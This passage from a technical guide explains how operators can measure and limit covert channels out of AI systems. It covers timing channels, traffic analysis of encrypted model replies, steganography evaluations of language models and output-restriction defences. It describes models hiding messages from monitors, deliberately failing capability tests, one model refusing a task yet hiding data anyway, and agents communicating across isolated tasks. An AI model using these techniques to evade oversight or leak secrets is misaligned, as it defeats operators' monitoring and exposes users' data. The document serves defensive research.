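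In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favourite animal without using a teacher model. They generated uniformly random numbers and chose which ones the model learned from. The original numbers did not contain the preference, so a filter could not have found it there. The work is preliminary, but it suggests that operators should also control who selects training data, and how.

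None of these experiments measures capacity. Identifying one of ten animals takes 3.3 bits, while 10,000 lists of ten three-digit numbers can carry about a million bits. The effect also does not grow with capacity. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that traits generally transferred more strongly through single digits than through three-digit numbers, although a three-digit number can carry three times as much information. The signal is also imprecise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), similar traits often increased more than the one the teacher had.

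Training data can contain hidden information even if the student trained on them doesn't change. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovered the teacher's instructions from data the teacher had produced, even when those data had failed to pass the teacher's trait to a student.

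## Measuring and slowing timing channels

An operator can count possible delays just as it counts possible wordings, except that each delay also takes time. A sender choosing between a short and a long pause can send more bits per second by using the short one more often. The capacity of a timing channel therefore depends on how long each signal takes.

### Capacity without noise

Suppose the receiver can tell apart two pauses, one lasting one unit of time and the other lasting two, and nothing disturbs them. Let $N(t)$ be the number of different sequences of pauses that fill exactly $t$ units. Every sequence ends with a short pause or a long one. Taking off a short pause leaves a sequence that fills $t-1$ units, and taking off a long one leaves a sequence that fills $t-2$, so

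$$N(t) = N(t-1) + N(t-2)$$

This gives 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 sequences for one to five units, and 89 for ten units. In the long run, the number grows by a constant factor $x$ with each extra unit. Putting $N(t) = Ax^t$ into the equation and dividing by $Ax^t$ gives

$$\frac{1}{x} + \frac{1}{x^2} = 1$$

The positive solution is $x = (1+\sqrt5)/2$, or about 1.618. The capacity is the number of bits per unit of time over a very long message:

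$$C = \lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{\log_2 N(t)}{t} = \log_2 x \approx 0.69 \text{ bits per unit}$$

The sender reaches this rate by using the short pause about 62% of the time. Shannon worked out the general method in 1948 for the dots, dashes and spaces of a telegraph. With more than two pause lengths, the equation has one term for each length. If the sender can pause for any whole number of units, the equation has infinitely many terms and its solution is $x = 2$, which gives one bit per unit. Kang and Moskowitz (1993) use this figure as a worst case in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, since real senders cannot wait indefinitely.

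On a computer, the time a signal takes can depend on the signal before it. Millen extended the method to such cases, and Gligor applied it to two channels in Secure Xenix. In the first, the sender either fills a shared table or leaves room in it, and the receiver tries to open a file, which fails if the table is full. Each signal takes between 18 and 30 milliseconds, and the capacity is 47.6 bits per second, enough to send the assistant's 256-bit key in 5.4 seconds. The second is the directory channel described earlier, in which a failed deletion takes three seconds. Its capacity is 0.51 bits per second, so sending the key would take more than eight minutes.

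Both calculations assume that no other program is running and that the sender and receiver lose no time synchronizing. Gligor recommends these assumptions because other programs can cut the rate by up to 75%, but nobody can guarantee that they will be running when the sender starts.

### Noise and queues

Millen, in *Covert Channel Capacity*, shows how much noise can matter with a machine that has a single switch. Any user can flip it. The sender signals by flipping it or leaving it alone, and the receiver then looks at its position. Other users may also flip it in the meantime. If $q$ is the probability that they flip it an even number of times, the capacity per look is

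$$C = 1 - H(q)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$. If nobody else touches the switch, the receiver gets one bit per look. If the others upset the signal 10% of the time, 0.53 bits get through, and at 50% nothing does. But a receiver who knows what the other users did can correct for it and recover the whole bit. Noise therefore protects a secret only if the receiver can't predict it.

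Ordinary network noise may not slow a timing channel enough. In *Detection of Covert Channel Encoding in Network Packet Delays*, Berk, Giani and Cybenko (2005) sent packets across 24 internet hops, using seven different delays between packets. Each delay could have carried 2.81 bits without noise. With the noise they measured, they calculated a capacity of 2.14 bits per delay, so about 120 delays could carry the key. The receiver could be anywhere on the packets' path, not only at their destination.

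Messages often pass through a queue, which handles them one at a time and takes a varying amount of time over each. The sender chooses when messages join, and the receiver sees when they leave. In *Bits Through Queues* (1996), Venkat Anantharam and Sergio Verdú worked out the capacity of this channel. For a given average handling time, it is lowest when the handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which the time a message has already waited says nothing about how much longer it will take. If such a queue can handle $\mu$ messages per second on average, then

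$$C = \frac{\mu}{e}\log_2 e \approx 0.53\,\mu \text{ bits per second}$$

Telling the sender when each message leaves does not raise this limit. A queue that can handle ten messages per second carries at least 5.3 bits per second, or the whole key in 48 seconds. An operator who only randomizes the handling times can't get below that rate without slowing the queue. To go lower, the operator has to make the departure times depend less on the arrival times.

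### Fixed release times and fuzzy time

Fixed release times remove that dependence. A trusted device buffers the output and sends one fixed-size block at every clock tick, adding padding if too little output is ready. Anyone who cannot tell padding from content sees the same traffic whatever the secret is, so the channel's capacity is zero. This method adds traffic, and output that becomes ready at random moments waits half an interval on average. Without padding, the device would have to skip a tick whenever it had nothing to send, and the sender could signal up to one bit per tick by holding its output back.

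Programs that share hardware can also signal by slowing each other down. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that AI agents testing the company's security found a way to communicate through shared hardware between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Gligor describes a way to schedule programs so that those with different security levels never run at the same time. This makes contention between them harmless, but in the worst case leaves all but one processor idle.

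Fuzzy time defends against timing channels with less loss of performance. The system hides the real time from its programs and gives them a clock that runs unevenly, by random amounts. A sender can still delay an event, but the receiver can't measure the delay accurately. Gligor reports that fuzzy time slowed a VAX, a common computer of the period, by only 5% to 6%. Fuzzy time adds noise but doesn't guarantee zero capacity, so a sender can compensate by repeating each signal. It also works only if the receiver depends on the system's clock, and the assistant's customers have their own clocks.

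An operator can further reduce the performance loss from delays by adding them only after failed operations. Many channels work by making an operation fail, as in the two Secure Xenix examples, so these delays slow the sender down. They rarely affect legitimate programs, whose operations seldom fail.

### The Pump

Kang and Moskowitz designed the Pump at the US Naval Research Laboratory for messages that travel from a system without secrets, called Low, to a system with secrets, called High. Low needs an acknowledgement for each message to determine which ones to send again. But if High sends the acknowledgements, it can leak secrets through their timing.

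The Pump stands between Low and High. When Low sends a message, the Pump stores it in a buffer and acknowledges it. The Pump then passes the message to High and deletes its own copy once High confirms receipt. As long as the buffer has room, Low gets its acknowledgements after a constant delay, whatever High does.

A hostile program in High can get around this by refusing messages until the buffer is full. The Pump then cannot acknowledge a new message until High accepts an old one, so High controls the timing again. If High uses delays of one and two units, the channel's capacity is 0.69 bits per unit, and with no limit on the length of the delays it approaches one bit per unit. If the shortest delay is ten milliseconds, the upper limit is 100 bits per second, the rate above which the Orange Book classed a channel's bandwidth as high.

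The Pump therefore also adds random delays to the acknowledgements, which lowers the capacity further. Kang and Moskowitz designed these delays so that the average wait stays the same when nobody is signalling. The protection therefore slows an honest system very little, whereas a fixed limit on the rate of acknowledgements would slow every system. In the assistant example, a Pump could handle price updates from the outside supplier. It would not help with the replies, because they travel in the other direction, from the system that holds the secrets.

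### Predictive mitigation

Aslan Askarov, Danfeng Zhang and Andrew Myers proposed predictive mitigation in 2010, which also releases output on a schedule but allows the schedule to change. A trusted device predicts when each output will be ready and releases it at that time. If an output isn't ready, the device counts a miss and switches to a slower schedule. As long as the predictions hold, the release times contain no new information, so only the misses can leak anything.

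The number of misses grows slowly. Suppose the interval between releases starts at one tick and doubles after each miss. The first miss takes at least one tick, the second at least two more and the third at least four more, so $m$ misses take at least $2^m - 1$ ticks. In $T$ ticks, there can be at most $\log_2(T+1)$ misses. Each of these either happens at one of the $T$ ticks or doesn't happen at all, which gives at most $T+1$ possibilities. The total leakage in bits is therefore limited to

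$$L \le \left(\log_2(T+1)\right)^2$$

With ticks of a tenth of a second, the limit is 389 bits for a day and 797 bits for a year. Without this limit, pauses of one and two ticks could carry about 600,000 bits in a day. The limit holds for any sender, including one that knows exactly how the device works.

However, a dishonest sender or a day with many accidental misses can make the service very slow. After ten misses, the interval would be 1,024 ticks, or 102 seconds. An operator can reset the schedule to a faster one, but every reset allows more leakage. The daily limit is also too high for the key, where a reasonable budget was 128 bits. Each miss carries at most 19.7 bits in a day, so the operator could keep to that budget by shutting the system down at the sixth miss. No such cutoff can protect the medical fact, because a single miss can reveal it.

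### What encrypted replies reveal

AI services usually stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text, but the size of an encrypted packet is the size of the text plus a constant. Anyone on the network path, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wifi, can record the size and timing of the packets.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this is enough to recognize a topic.

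One study asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to identify the money laundering questions from the encrypted traffic. On a scale where 100% is perfect and guessing gives about 50%, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models and 71% for the most resistant one. Packet sizes revealed more than timing did. For GPT-4o-mini, classifiers scored 98.6% using sizes alone and 76.7% using timing alone.

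McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find at least 5% of the target conversations with no false alarms. This extrapolation is shaky because even a test with no false alarms in 11,716 conversations about other topics could not rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 4,000. At that rate, an observer who found a fifth of the target conversations would get about twelve false alarms for each correct one.

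The length of a reply can leak information too. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work in which the total response time revealed the number of tokens, which in turn revealed the language of a translation or the result of a classification. The example assistant avoids this because all its replies have 500 tokens.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, creates another pattern. A faster method guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all at once. When the guesses are right, several tokens go out together in a larger packet, so the packet sizes show which parts of the reply were easy to guess. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used this to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. At a temperature of 0.3, they were right between 77.6% and 100% of the time, depending on the type of speculative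 decoding, compared with 2% for random guessing. At a temperature of 1, the range was 24% to 99.6%. When they trained on stand-ins instead of the actual questions, such as questions about the 50 most common diseases, they still recovered the disease or symptoms 20% to 40% of the time.

### The providers' fixes

After McDonald and Bar Or warned the providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each packet. In tests on GPT-4o-mini, three possible defences each helped only a little:

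| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less smooth streaming |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending five tokens at a time worked much better for most of the other models tested. McDonald and Bar Or thought random padding probably made the attack impractical for now, but that better attacks could change this.

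Wei and colleagues found that random padding cut their attack's accuracy by 70% but made the data in each packet up to 8.7 times larger. Padding every packet to the same size cut accuracy by 98%, roughly to the level of guessing, but made the data 230 times larger.

A provider's fix may also fail to reach the user. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and found only one fully defended, the chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. Many other companies build their own chatbots on a provider's model, and their software may unpack tokens that the provider grouped or padded and send them to the user one by one. In tests on one such chatbot built on GPT-4o, *NetEcho* had 92% accuracy in identifying which of ten medical topics a conversation was about, compared with 73% for traffic directly from the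 provider.

They then tried to reconstruct whole conversations. Their system collects its own conversations with the same service, finds those with traffic similar to the target's, and has a language model write text that fits the observed packet sizes. It recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average, measured by similarity to the original. The medical questions followed a set format, which makes them easier to guess than ordinary chat.

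More recent work suggests that the problem persists. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. They identified the model from the traffic 97.7% of the time, and which of six types of question was asked 76.7% of the time. They also identified which of ten types of task a group of AI agents was working on, up to 90.7% of the time. They ran open-weight models on their own server and used only ten questions of each type, so the results may not carry over to commercial services.

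### When there is a willing sender

All of these attacks exploit accidental leaks. The observer learns only what the traffic happens to reveal, usually something about the user's question. A deliberate sender can choose what to reveal, including a key that would not otherwise affect the traffic. It can also choose signals that are easy to tell apart and add an error-correcting code. The accuracy of these attacks therefore does not indicate the channel's capacity.

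A model can do this without any control over the server. If it signals the medical fact by opening with "Certainly" or "Of course", the first packet may contain nine letters or just the two in "Of". Someone on the network path could then learn the fact from the packet's size, without decrypting anything. Random padding makes such signals less reliable but does not stop them. If padding made the receiver misread one packet in four, Millen's formula would still give 0.19 bits per packet. A reply sent in 500 packets could carry 94 bits, and three replies could carry the key.

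Some defences against accidental timing leaks do not stop deliberate ones. *Mirage* (2026) deals with services that reuse stored computations when a new request resembles an earlier one. Reuse makes the reply start sooner, which can reveal what another user asked. Delaying only the first token is unsafe because the model keeps generating, and the tokens that pile up behind it can reveal the delay. Mirage instead delays every token by the same amount. This hides whether the service reused anything but preserves the gaps between tokens, so a server could still send the key by encoding it in those gaps.

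### The assistant's streaming delays

Suppose the assistant normally produces a token every 20 milliseconds, so a 500-token reply takes ten seconds. A compromised server can delay any token by another 20 milliseconds, and the receiver can reliably detect the difference. Each token then takes either one or two 20-millisecond units, which gives a capacity of 0.69 bits per unit, or 34.7 bits per second. Sending the key at that rate takes a little over seven seconds. If the sender can take longer, it can use both delays equally often and send 500 bits in one reply.

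Suppose a trusted device releases the reply in five blocks of 100 tokens, at 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 seconds. An honest server needs only two seconds per block, so it is always on time. McDonald and Bar Or estimate about 4.5 characters per token, so a block has about 450 characters. Padding each block to 1,000 bytes hides its exact length and roughly doubles the traffic, but padding every token separately would add far more.

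If every block is on time, the delays carry nothing. A compromised server can still make a block late, and how much that reveals depends on what the device does next:

| Release rule | Possible timings | Hidden bits per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token, after 20 or 40 milliseconds | $2^{500}$ | 500 |
| Five blocks, each late block waits for a later slot, ten slots in all | 638 | 9.3 |
| Five blocks, and the device cancels the rest if one is late | 6 | 2.6 |
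| The whole reply at 15 seconds, or an error message | 2 | 1 |

The strictest rule still leaves one bit. If the device disguises the error message as a normal reply of the same size, someone on the network path can't read even that bit, but the customer can still see that the reply failed.

The operator can reduce the customer's share by limiting failures. If no more than one reply in 1,000 may fail, failures carry at most 0.011 bits per reply on average, and leaking the key would take more than 22,000 replies. Keeping failures this rare means the customer waits 15 seconds for the first word to appear. A single well-chosen failure could still reveal a medical fact.

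## Testing how much a channel carries in practice

The limits described so far come from counting possibilities or adding up entropies. An operator can also measure a channel by trying to send a secret through it. This gives only a lower bound on the capacity, because a better sender and receiver might get more through.

Let $X$ be the secret, $Y$ the reply and $\hat X$ the receiver's reading of it. The receiver works only from the reply and a code that doesn't depend on the secret, so its reading can't contain more information about the secret than the reply does. The reply in turn can't contain more than the capacity $C$ allows:

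$$I(X;\hat X) \le I(X;Y) \le C$$

A high test score proves that the channel can leak information, but a low score may only mean that the sender or the receiver did the task badly. The true capacity lies between the test result and an upper limit such as the entropy.

Changing only the receiver can greatly change the result. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 158 texts, each with a binary message encoded in whether words had an odd or even number of letters. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had written 153 of the texts, decoded 157 of the messages, while GPT-5.4-mini decoded 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 decoded one. An operator who tested only with Claude Haiku 4.5 would have concluded that the texts posed almost no risk.

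### Setting up a test

To measure how much of a key the assistant can leak through its wording, the operator draws a new secret from a random number generator for every trial and gives it only to the assistant. The receiver gets the assistant's reply and the code. If the secret were a familiar phrase, the receiver could guess the missing parts, and the score would be too high.

The operator then checks that the message can be decoded before adding any defence. If decoding fails on an unprotected channel, a failure with the defence in place wouldn't show that the defence works. Once decoding succeeds, the operator repeats the trials with the defence and compares the results.

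Both results also need to be compared with chance. A guess at a yes-or-no fact is right half the time, and a guess at a 16-bit secret is right once in 65,536 attempts. Searching a text for a message in many different ways makes a chance match more likely. Tailor and colleagues found that 706 of their 7,200 texts seemed to contain the private message in patterns their instructions had not specified. To check whether these were chance matches, they applied the same search to 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages and found none. Zero matches in 1,500 texts is compatible with a true chance rate of up to about 0.2%, or 14 texts in 7,200, so chance can't explain the 706.

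### From errors to bits

Suppose the receiver gets a share $e$ of the bits wrong. If the errors are independent, and a 0 is as likely to flip as a 1, the formula that Millen used for his switch applies. The capacity per bit sent is $1 - h(e)$, where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities $e$ and $1-e$. For a randomly chosen 256-bit key sent once, the formula gives:

| Wrong bits | Information per bit | Information about the key | Chance that the whole key is right |
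|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 256 bits | 100% |
| 1% | 0.92 bits | 235 bits | 7.6% |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 136 bits | 2 in a trillion |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 48 bits | $10^{-32}$ |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits | $10^{-77}$ |

Real errors often come in clusters, for example when the receiver loses its place in a text. Suppose each reply carries 256 bits, four replies in five arrive perfectly, and the fifth is pure noise. Half the bits in the noisy reply still match by chance, so 10% of all bits are wrong and the formula gives 136 bits per reply. The true figure is about 204. If the secret is random and the error rate is accurate, the formula can understate but never overstate the information that got through.

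The error rate is an estimate, so the result needs a confidence interval. The table below assumes the assistant sends one random bit per reply. It uses 95% Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions that works well with small samples.

| Replies tested | Read correctly | Interval for accuracy | Interval for hidden bits per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% | 0.03 to 0.87 |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% | 0.39 to 0.65 |
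| 200 | 100 | 43% to 57% | 0 to 0.014 |

Ten trials show almost nothing about the size of the leak. When each reply carries many bits, the operator should count replies, not bits, as trials, because one error can corrupt all the later bits in a reply.

The last row shows why it is hard to clear a channel by testing it. A receiver who does no better than chance in 200 replies could still be getting 0.014 bits from each, or one bit in about 74 replies. In general, a result at chance over $n$ replies can't rule out a leak of roughly $2.8/n$ bits per reply. To rule out a total leak of one bit over 10,000 replies, the operator would need about 28,000 trials, and even then the result would apply only to the sender and receiver in the test.

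### Recovery, accuracy and detection

Many studies report full-message recovery, the share of trials in which the receiver gets the entire secret right. This measure suits the case of a thief who needs a complete key and has one chance to get it, but it can badly underestimate leakage. If 10% of bits were wrong, the receiver would almost never recover a whole key, yet it would learn 136 bits of information, more than the 128-bit budget suggested earlier for the key. With a good error-correcting code, a sender could deliver the entire key at that error rate by sending about 480 bits.

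A failed recovery also doesn't show whether the sender or the receiver failed. Tailor and colleagues wrote a program that checked each text for its message without relying on the receiving model. It found 168 texts that contained a message the receiver had missed. The program could recognise only certain patterns, so there may have been more.

Bit accuracy comes closer than a detector's score to measuring the leak, because the operator can convert it into bits. A detector's score measures how well an observer can tell altered outputs from unaltered ones, so neither a low score nor a high one limits the number of hidden bits. Pang and Bai's classifier scored close to chance on texts that used over 98% of the available entropy, while a detector could score 100% on replies full of garbled code that no receiver can read.

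### What the receiver gains over the observer

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose measuring how much more useful an output is to the receiver than to the observer. They choose a task, such as guessing a fact, and a score, such as the percentage of correct answers. The receiver attempts the task with and without the output, and the difference is its gain, $G_R$. A trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code does the same, which gives the observer's gain, $G_O$. The steganographic gap and its normalised form are

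$$\Delta = G_R - G_O, \qquad \tilde\Delta = \frac{G_R - G_O}{G_R}$$

If the medical fact is equally likely to be yes or no, and an assistant opens with "Certainly" for yes and "Of course" for no, the receiver's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 percentage points. An observer who sees nothing odd in the openings stays at 50%, so the gap is 50 points and the normalised gap is 1. If a vague suspicion about the openings raises the observer's accuracy to 60%, the gap falls to 40 points and the normalised gap to 0.8.

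In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to reason about coin flips in codewords. The receiver was trained on "Sun" and "East" for heads, and "Moon" and "West" for tails. Reading the coded reasoning raised its accuracy by 52 points. An observer trained only on "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points, so the normalised gap was 15/52, or 0.29. For an observer trained on none of the codewords, the gap was 0.92.

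This approach doesn't need a sample of innocent text for comparison, which is hard to get for a model's reasoning. It can also reveal a message that no statistical test could find, as long as the message changes what the receiver does.

But the gap can be zero even when information leaks. If the observer works out what "Certainly" means, both sides gain 50 points and the gap disappears, although the reply still gives away the whole fact. Anwar and colleagues found a similar case in a model they had trained to summarise loan applications, writing negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones without naming their nationality. Another model could use the tone to predict the loan decision as accurately as the model that wrote the summaries, so there was no positive gap. For a leak budget, the operator therefore needs the receiver's own gain, because the gap shows only how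 well the sender concealed the information.

The result also depends on the task. When Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers alone, the observer could still use the reasoning to answer mathematics questions. The same scrambling hid the model's remarks that it was being evaluated. An operator who tests only for the key could miss a leak of the medical fact.

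The method requires the operator to intercept the output, show it to both sides in a safe setting and see its effect within the test. Schroeder de Witt doubts that such effects will always appear in time to prevent harm. The operator also needs access to the receiver. That is easy if a model is leaving messages for itself, as in Anwar and colleagues' experiments, but an unknown customer will not give the operator access to a private decoder.

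### What models can hide without special training

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that Zolkowski and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier models could pass hidden messages. Later evaluations give a better idea of how much the models can hide.

*NEST* tested whether 34 models could hide digits in the first letters of their sentences while answering an ordinary question. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on four-digit sequences, getting the whole sequence right in 54% of trials and 92% of the individual digits right. Longer sequences were much harder, and no model got a complete sequence of 16 or more digits right. A monitoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not detect the hidden digits.

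In September 2026, Schulz and colleagues reported stronger results with eight newer models. Each prompt described a code and gave two worked examples. The model had to hide ten symbols, each with five possible values, in the formatting of one or two sentences. Accuracy stayed near 100% at every position, compared with 20% for guessing, and several combinations of model and code did not look suspicious to a monitoring model. Ten random symbols carry 23 bits, so twelve replies could deliver the assistant's key.

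The same models were much worse at hidden reasoning, where a model has to work something out inside the disguised text. With codes that could fit any text, none solved more of the hidden problems than it did without written reasoning. But GPT-5.5 succeeded when the visible task was to try different ways of packing a set of items, which gave it many arbitrary choices. It hid 24 yes-or-no steps without error and got 92% of the hidden problems right, compared with 46% without written reasoning. An assistant that already holds a key doesn't need hidden reasoning, because it only has to copy the key into its replies.

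Models can also fill in parts of a code themselves. Tailor and colleagues told Gemini 3.5 Flash to encode messages in binary but didn't specify how to fit the digits into a text. Their original checking program looked for literal strings of 0s and 1s and found none, but Gemini read back 331 of its 400 messages. It had encoded many of these in the lengths or first letters of words.

*How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues, 2026) describes an October test in which Claude Fable 5.1 had to hide each of 50 short messages in a picture, using a code it devised itself. In 33 of the 50 pictures, it encoded letters in the heights of objects, most often buildings in a night skyline. The models that tried to read the messages saw only the finished picture and had no code agreed in advance.

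*Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra read 44 of the 50 messages (95% interval: 76% to 94%) and a new session of Fable 5.1 read 39 (65% to 87%). The intervals overlap, so fifty pictures are too few to be sure that Astra reads the messages more accurately.

One picture used the heights of 40 stars to spell "The monster acts on the moonshine module". Forty random choices among 26 letters and a space would carry 190 bits. Shannon estimated that English leaves about half of a text to free choice, so an ordinary sentence of that length would carry about 95 bits. The key would fit into 54 stars.

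Because the readers needed no shared secret, an operator with the same models could read these messages too. Anwar and colleagues' gap would then be small, but only if the operator thought to look. The researchers told the readers to search for a message and let them use Python. Dellinger reports that somebody who tried the example picture without that instruction and Python needed quite leading prompts before either model found the message. An operator who checked every picture this way would also need to know how often the models report messages in pictures that contain none.

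### How tests mislead

An evaluation can greatly understate a channel's capacity if the sender is bad at encoding. In *NEST*, no model could reliably hide digits in invisible characters or double spaces, yet a few lines of code could do so without a mistake. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a compromised server could hide, or a model that can write and run its own code. Tailor and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to hide messages in the first letters of alternate sentences, and it placed every letter correctly in only 17 of 400 texts. In 337 of the 400, it hadn't written enough sentences.

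A little training can remove such weaknesses. Schulz and colleagues trained a fairly small Qwen model to hide given values in its answers, and it became almost perfectly accurate within about a hundred training steps. Receivers can improve even faster. When told where to look, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from reading 5 of Tailor and colleagues' 72 test messages to reading 57. An operator should therefore test with the best sender and receiver it can build, including ordinary programs.

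A test overstates a channel's capacity when the receiver can guess the secret. The sequences in *NEST* were arithmetic runs, such as 1 to 8, and Claude Opus 4.5 encoded runs of eight single digits perfectly. Eight random digits would carry 26.6 bits. But only three rising runs of eight single digits exist, starting at 0, 1 or 2, so a receiver who knows the format needs just 1.6 bits to identify one. The model still had to place eight letters correctly and might manage random digits too, but the test doesn't show that it can.

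Tailor and colleagues tested whether a receiver was reading the hidden message or guessing it. They edited texts that Gemini 3.5 Flash had read correctly, changing the hidden message by one character, for example from "me" to "ne". Gemini still gave the old message in 44 of 58 cases and gave the new one in only four. When they replaced the whole message, it read the new one in 48 of 49 cases. The most likely explanation is that Gemini reads most of the message and corrects anything that looks like a spelling mistake, which would help with English words but introduce errors into a random key.

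Models can also score badly because they refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.7 refused *NEST*'s instructions and returned empty answers. GPT-5.2 often refused too, but in six of 644 trials it refused and then hid part of the message anyway. Schulz and colleagues had to leave Claude models out of most of their tests because of refusals, though the packing task did not trigger any. A refusal under one wording is therefore poor evidence that a model can't do the task, and the operator should count refusals separately from failed attempts.

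Open refusals are visible, but a model that recognises a test could also make deliberate mistakes and score the same as a model without the skill. Testers who pose as the model's partner may not detect the skill either. Schroeder de Witt points out that such tests stop working once agents can authenticate each other, because an agent could then send hidden messages only to a partner that proves its identity.

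## Restricting outputs to fixed forms

A sender that hides its abilities during a test can make a channel look smaller than it is. An operator can avoid this problem by limiting what the sender may output instead of measuring how much it hides. If every output must be one of $N$ permitted values, each output carries at most $\log_2 N$ hidden bits. This limit is the same whether the sender is a compromised server, a model that has learned a code of its own, or an outsider who plants instructions.

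### Counting the possible outputs

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves this limit for any program that turns a secret into an output. The proof starts from the same entropy limit used for free text but doesn't require model probabilities. A sender reaches the limit if the secret determines the output and every possible output is equally likely.

The limit also holds whatever the receiver already knows. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a program that checks a guess against a 64-bit password and answers only "right" or "wrong". If the password is random, the answer reveals about $3.5 \times 10^{-18}$ bits on average. If the guess has an even chance of being right, it reveals one bit. The limit is one bit in both cases because there are only two possible answers.

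Counting possible outputs also has a practical advantage, based on a result described in *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023). Seventeen runs with the same public input and all different outputs are enough to refute the claim that a program has at most sixteen possible outputs, but no fixed number of runs is enough to refute a limit on Shannon entropy. Nobody can analyse a language model this way, but an operator can put a small conventional program between the model and the outside world and analyse that program instead.

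### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding makes a model keep to a permitted form. The operator supplies a schema, which describes the fields an output must have and the values each may take. Before the model picks each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero. If the answer must be a whole number from 0 to 15 and the model has written "1", it can only stop or add a digit from 0 to 5.

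The software that runs models already uses this method to get tool calls in the right format, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues note in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Most model providers offer it as "structured outputs", according to Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025).

Constrained decoding restricts the model, but a compromised server can skip it, so a trusted program outside the server has to check the result. That program must check the exact characters, because a schema may allow more variety than the operator intended. JSON, the usual format for structured outputs, permits extra spaces and lets fields appear in any order. The order of three fields alone can carry 2.6 bits. It is safest for the model to send only the number of a reply and for the trusted program to look up the text and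 write it out.

The value of $N$ has to include everything the receiver can tell apart, not only the replies on the list:

| What the receiver may observe | Possible outcomes | Hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of 16 replies, always on time | 16 | 4 |
| The same, or a refusal | 17 | 4.09 |
| The same, or a refusal or an error message | 18 | 4.17 |
| Any of these 18, at any of ten distinguishable times | 180 | 7.49 |

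A refusal adds little, but uncontrolled delays nearly double the total. The operator can return to 16 outcomes by releasing every reply at a fixed time and replacing any invalid reply with one from the list, such as "A member of staff will contact you".

### Fixed replies and rounded scores

With sixteen fixed replies, the example assistant can leak at most four bits per reply. It would need at least 64 replies to send the 256-bit key, whereas a single 500-token reply in free text could contain the whole key. An operator who limits the leak to 128 bits would have to replace the key after 32 replies. The assistant could still reveal the medical fact in one reply, even if the list had only two entries.

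Suppose the assistant also sends the outside supplier a record for each booking. Three fields have four options each, and a fourth gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the appointment suits the client, to four decimal places. The three fields have 64 combinations and the score has 10,001 possible values, so the record can carry

$$\log_2(4^3 \times 10{,}001) \approx 19.3 \text{ bits}$$

Rounding the score to one decimal place leaves 11 values and lowers the total to 9.5 bits. Leaking the key then takes 28 records instead of 14. If the supplier only needs to know whether the score is high or low, the record can report just that, which lowers the total to seven bits. The trusted program has to do the rounding, because a dishonest sender could skip it and hide data in the extra digits.

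### Canonical forms

Many useful outputs can't come from a short list because too many different answers could be correct. The operator can still allow only one canonical form for each set of equivalent answers, which removes the choice among them. It is better for the trusted program to convert an output to this form than to reject it, because a rejection is something else the receiver can observe.

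The program can sort a list by date and break ties with a fixed rule, which leaves the AI only the choice of items. A rule such as "offer the ten earliest" would remove that choice too, provided the program can itself determine which appointments suit the client. Numbers need a fixed precision and a single notation, since 4.2, 4.20 and 4.2e0 all have the same value.

Code takes more work. The short billing function discussed earlier had 14 bits of free choice:

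- Fixing the layout and deleting comments removes four bits.
- Sorting the two middle lines, and the factors within each, removes three.
- Renaming the two variables in order of appearance removes six.
- Sorting the two terms of the sum removes the last one.

The program has to rename the variables before sorting the sum. Otherwise, a sender could influence the result by choosing a name that comes earlier or later in the alphabet.

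Even then, the program handles only the choices on the list. The version that subtracts the discount before adding the tax would still end up as a different function. No method can reduce all equivalent programs to one form, because no method can decide in general whether two programs do the same thing. Programmers would also lose useful comments and meaningful names.

### Answers with one correct value

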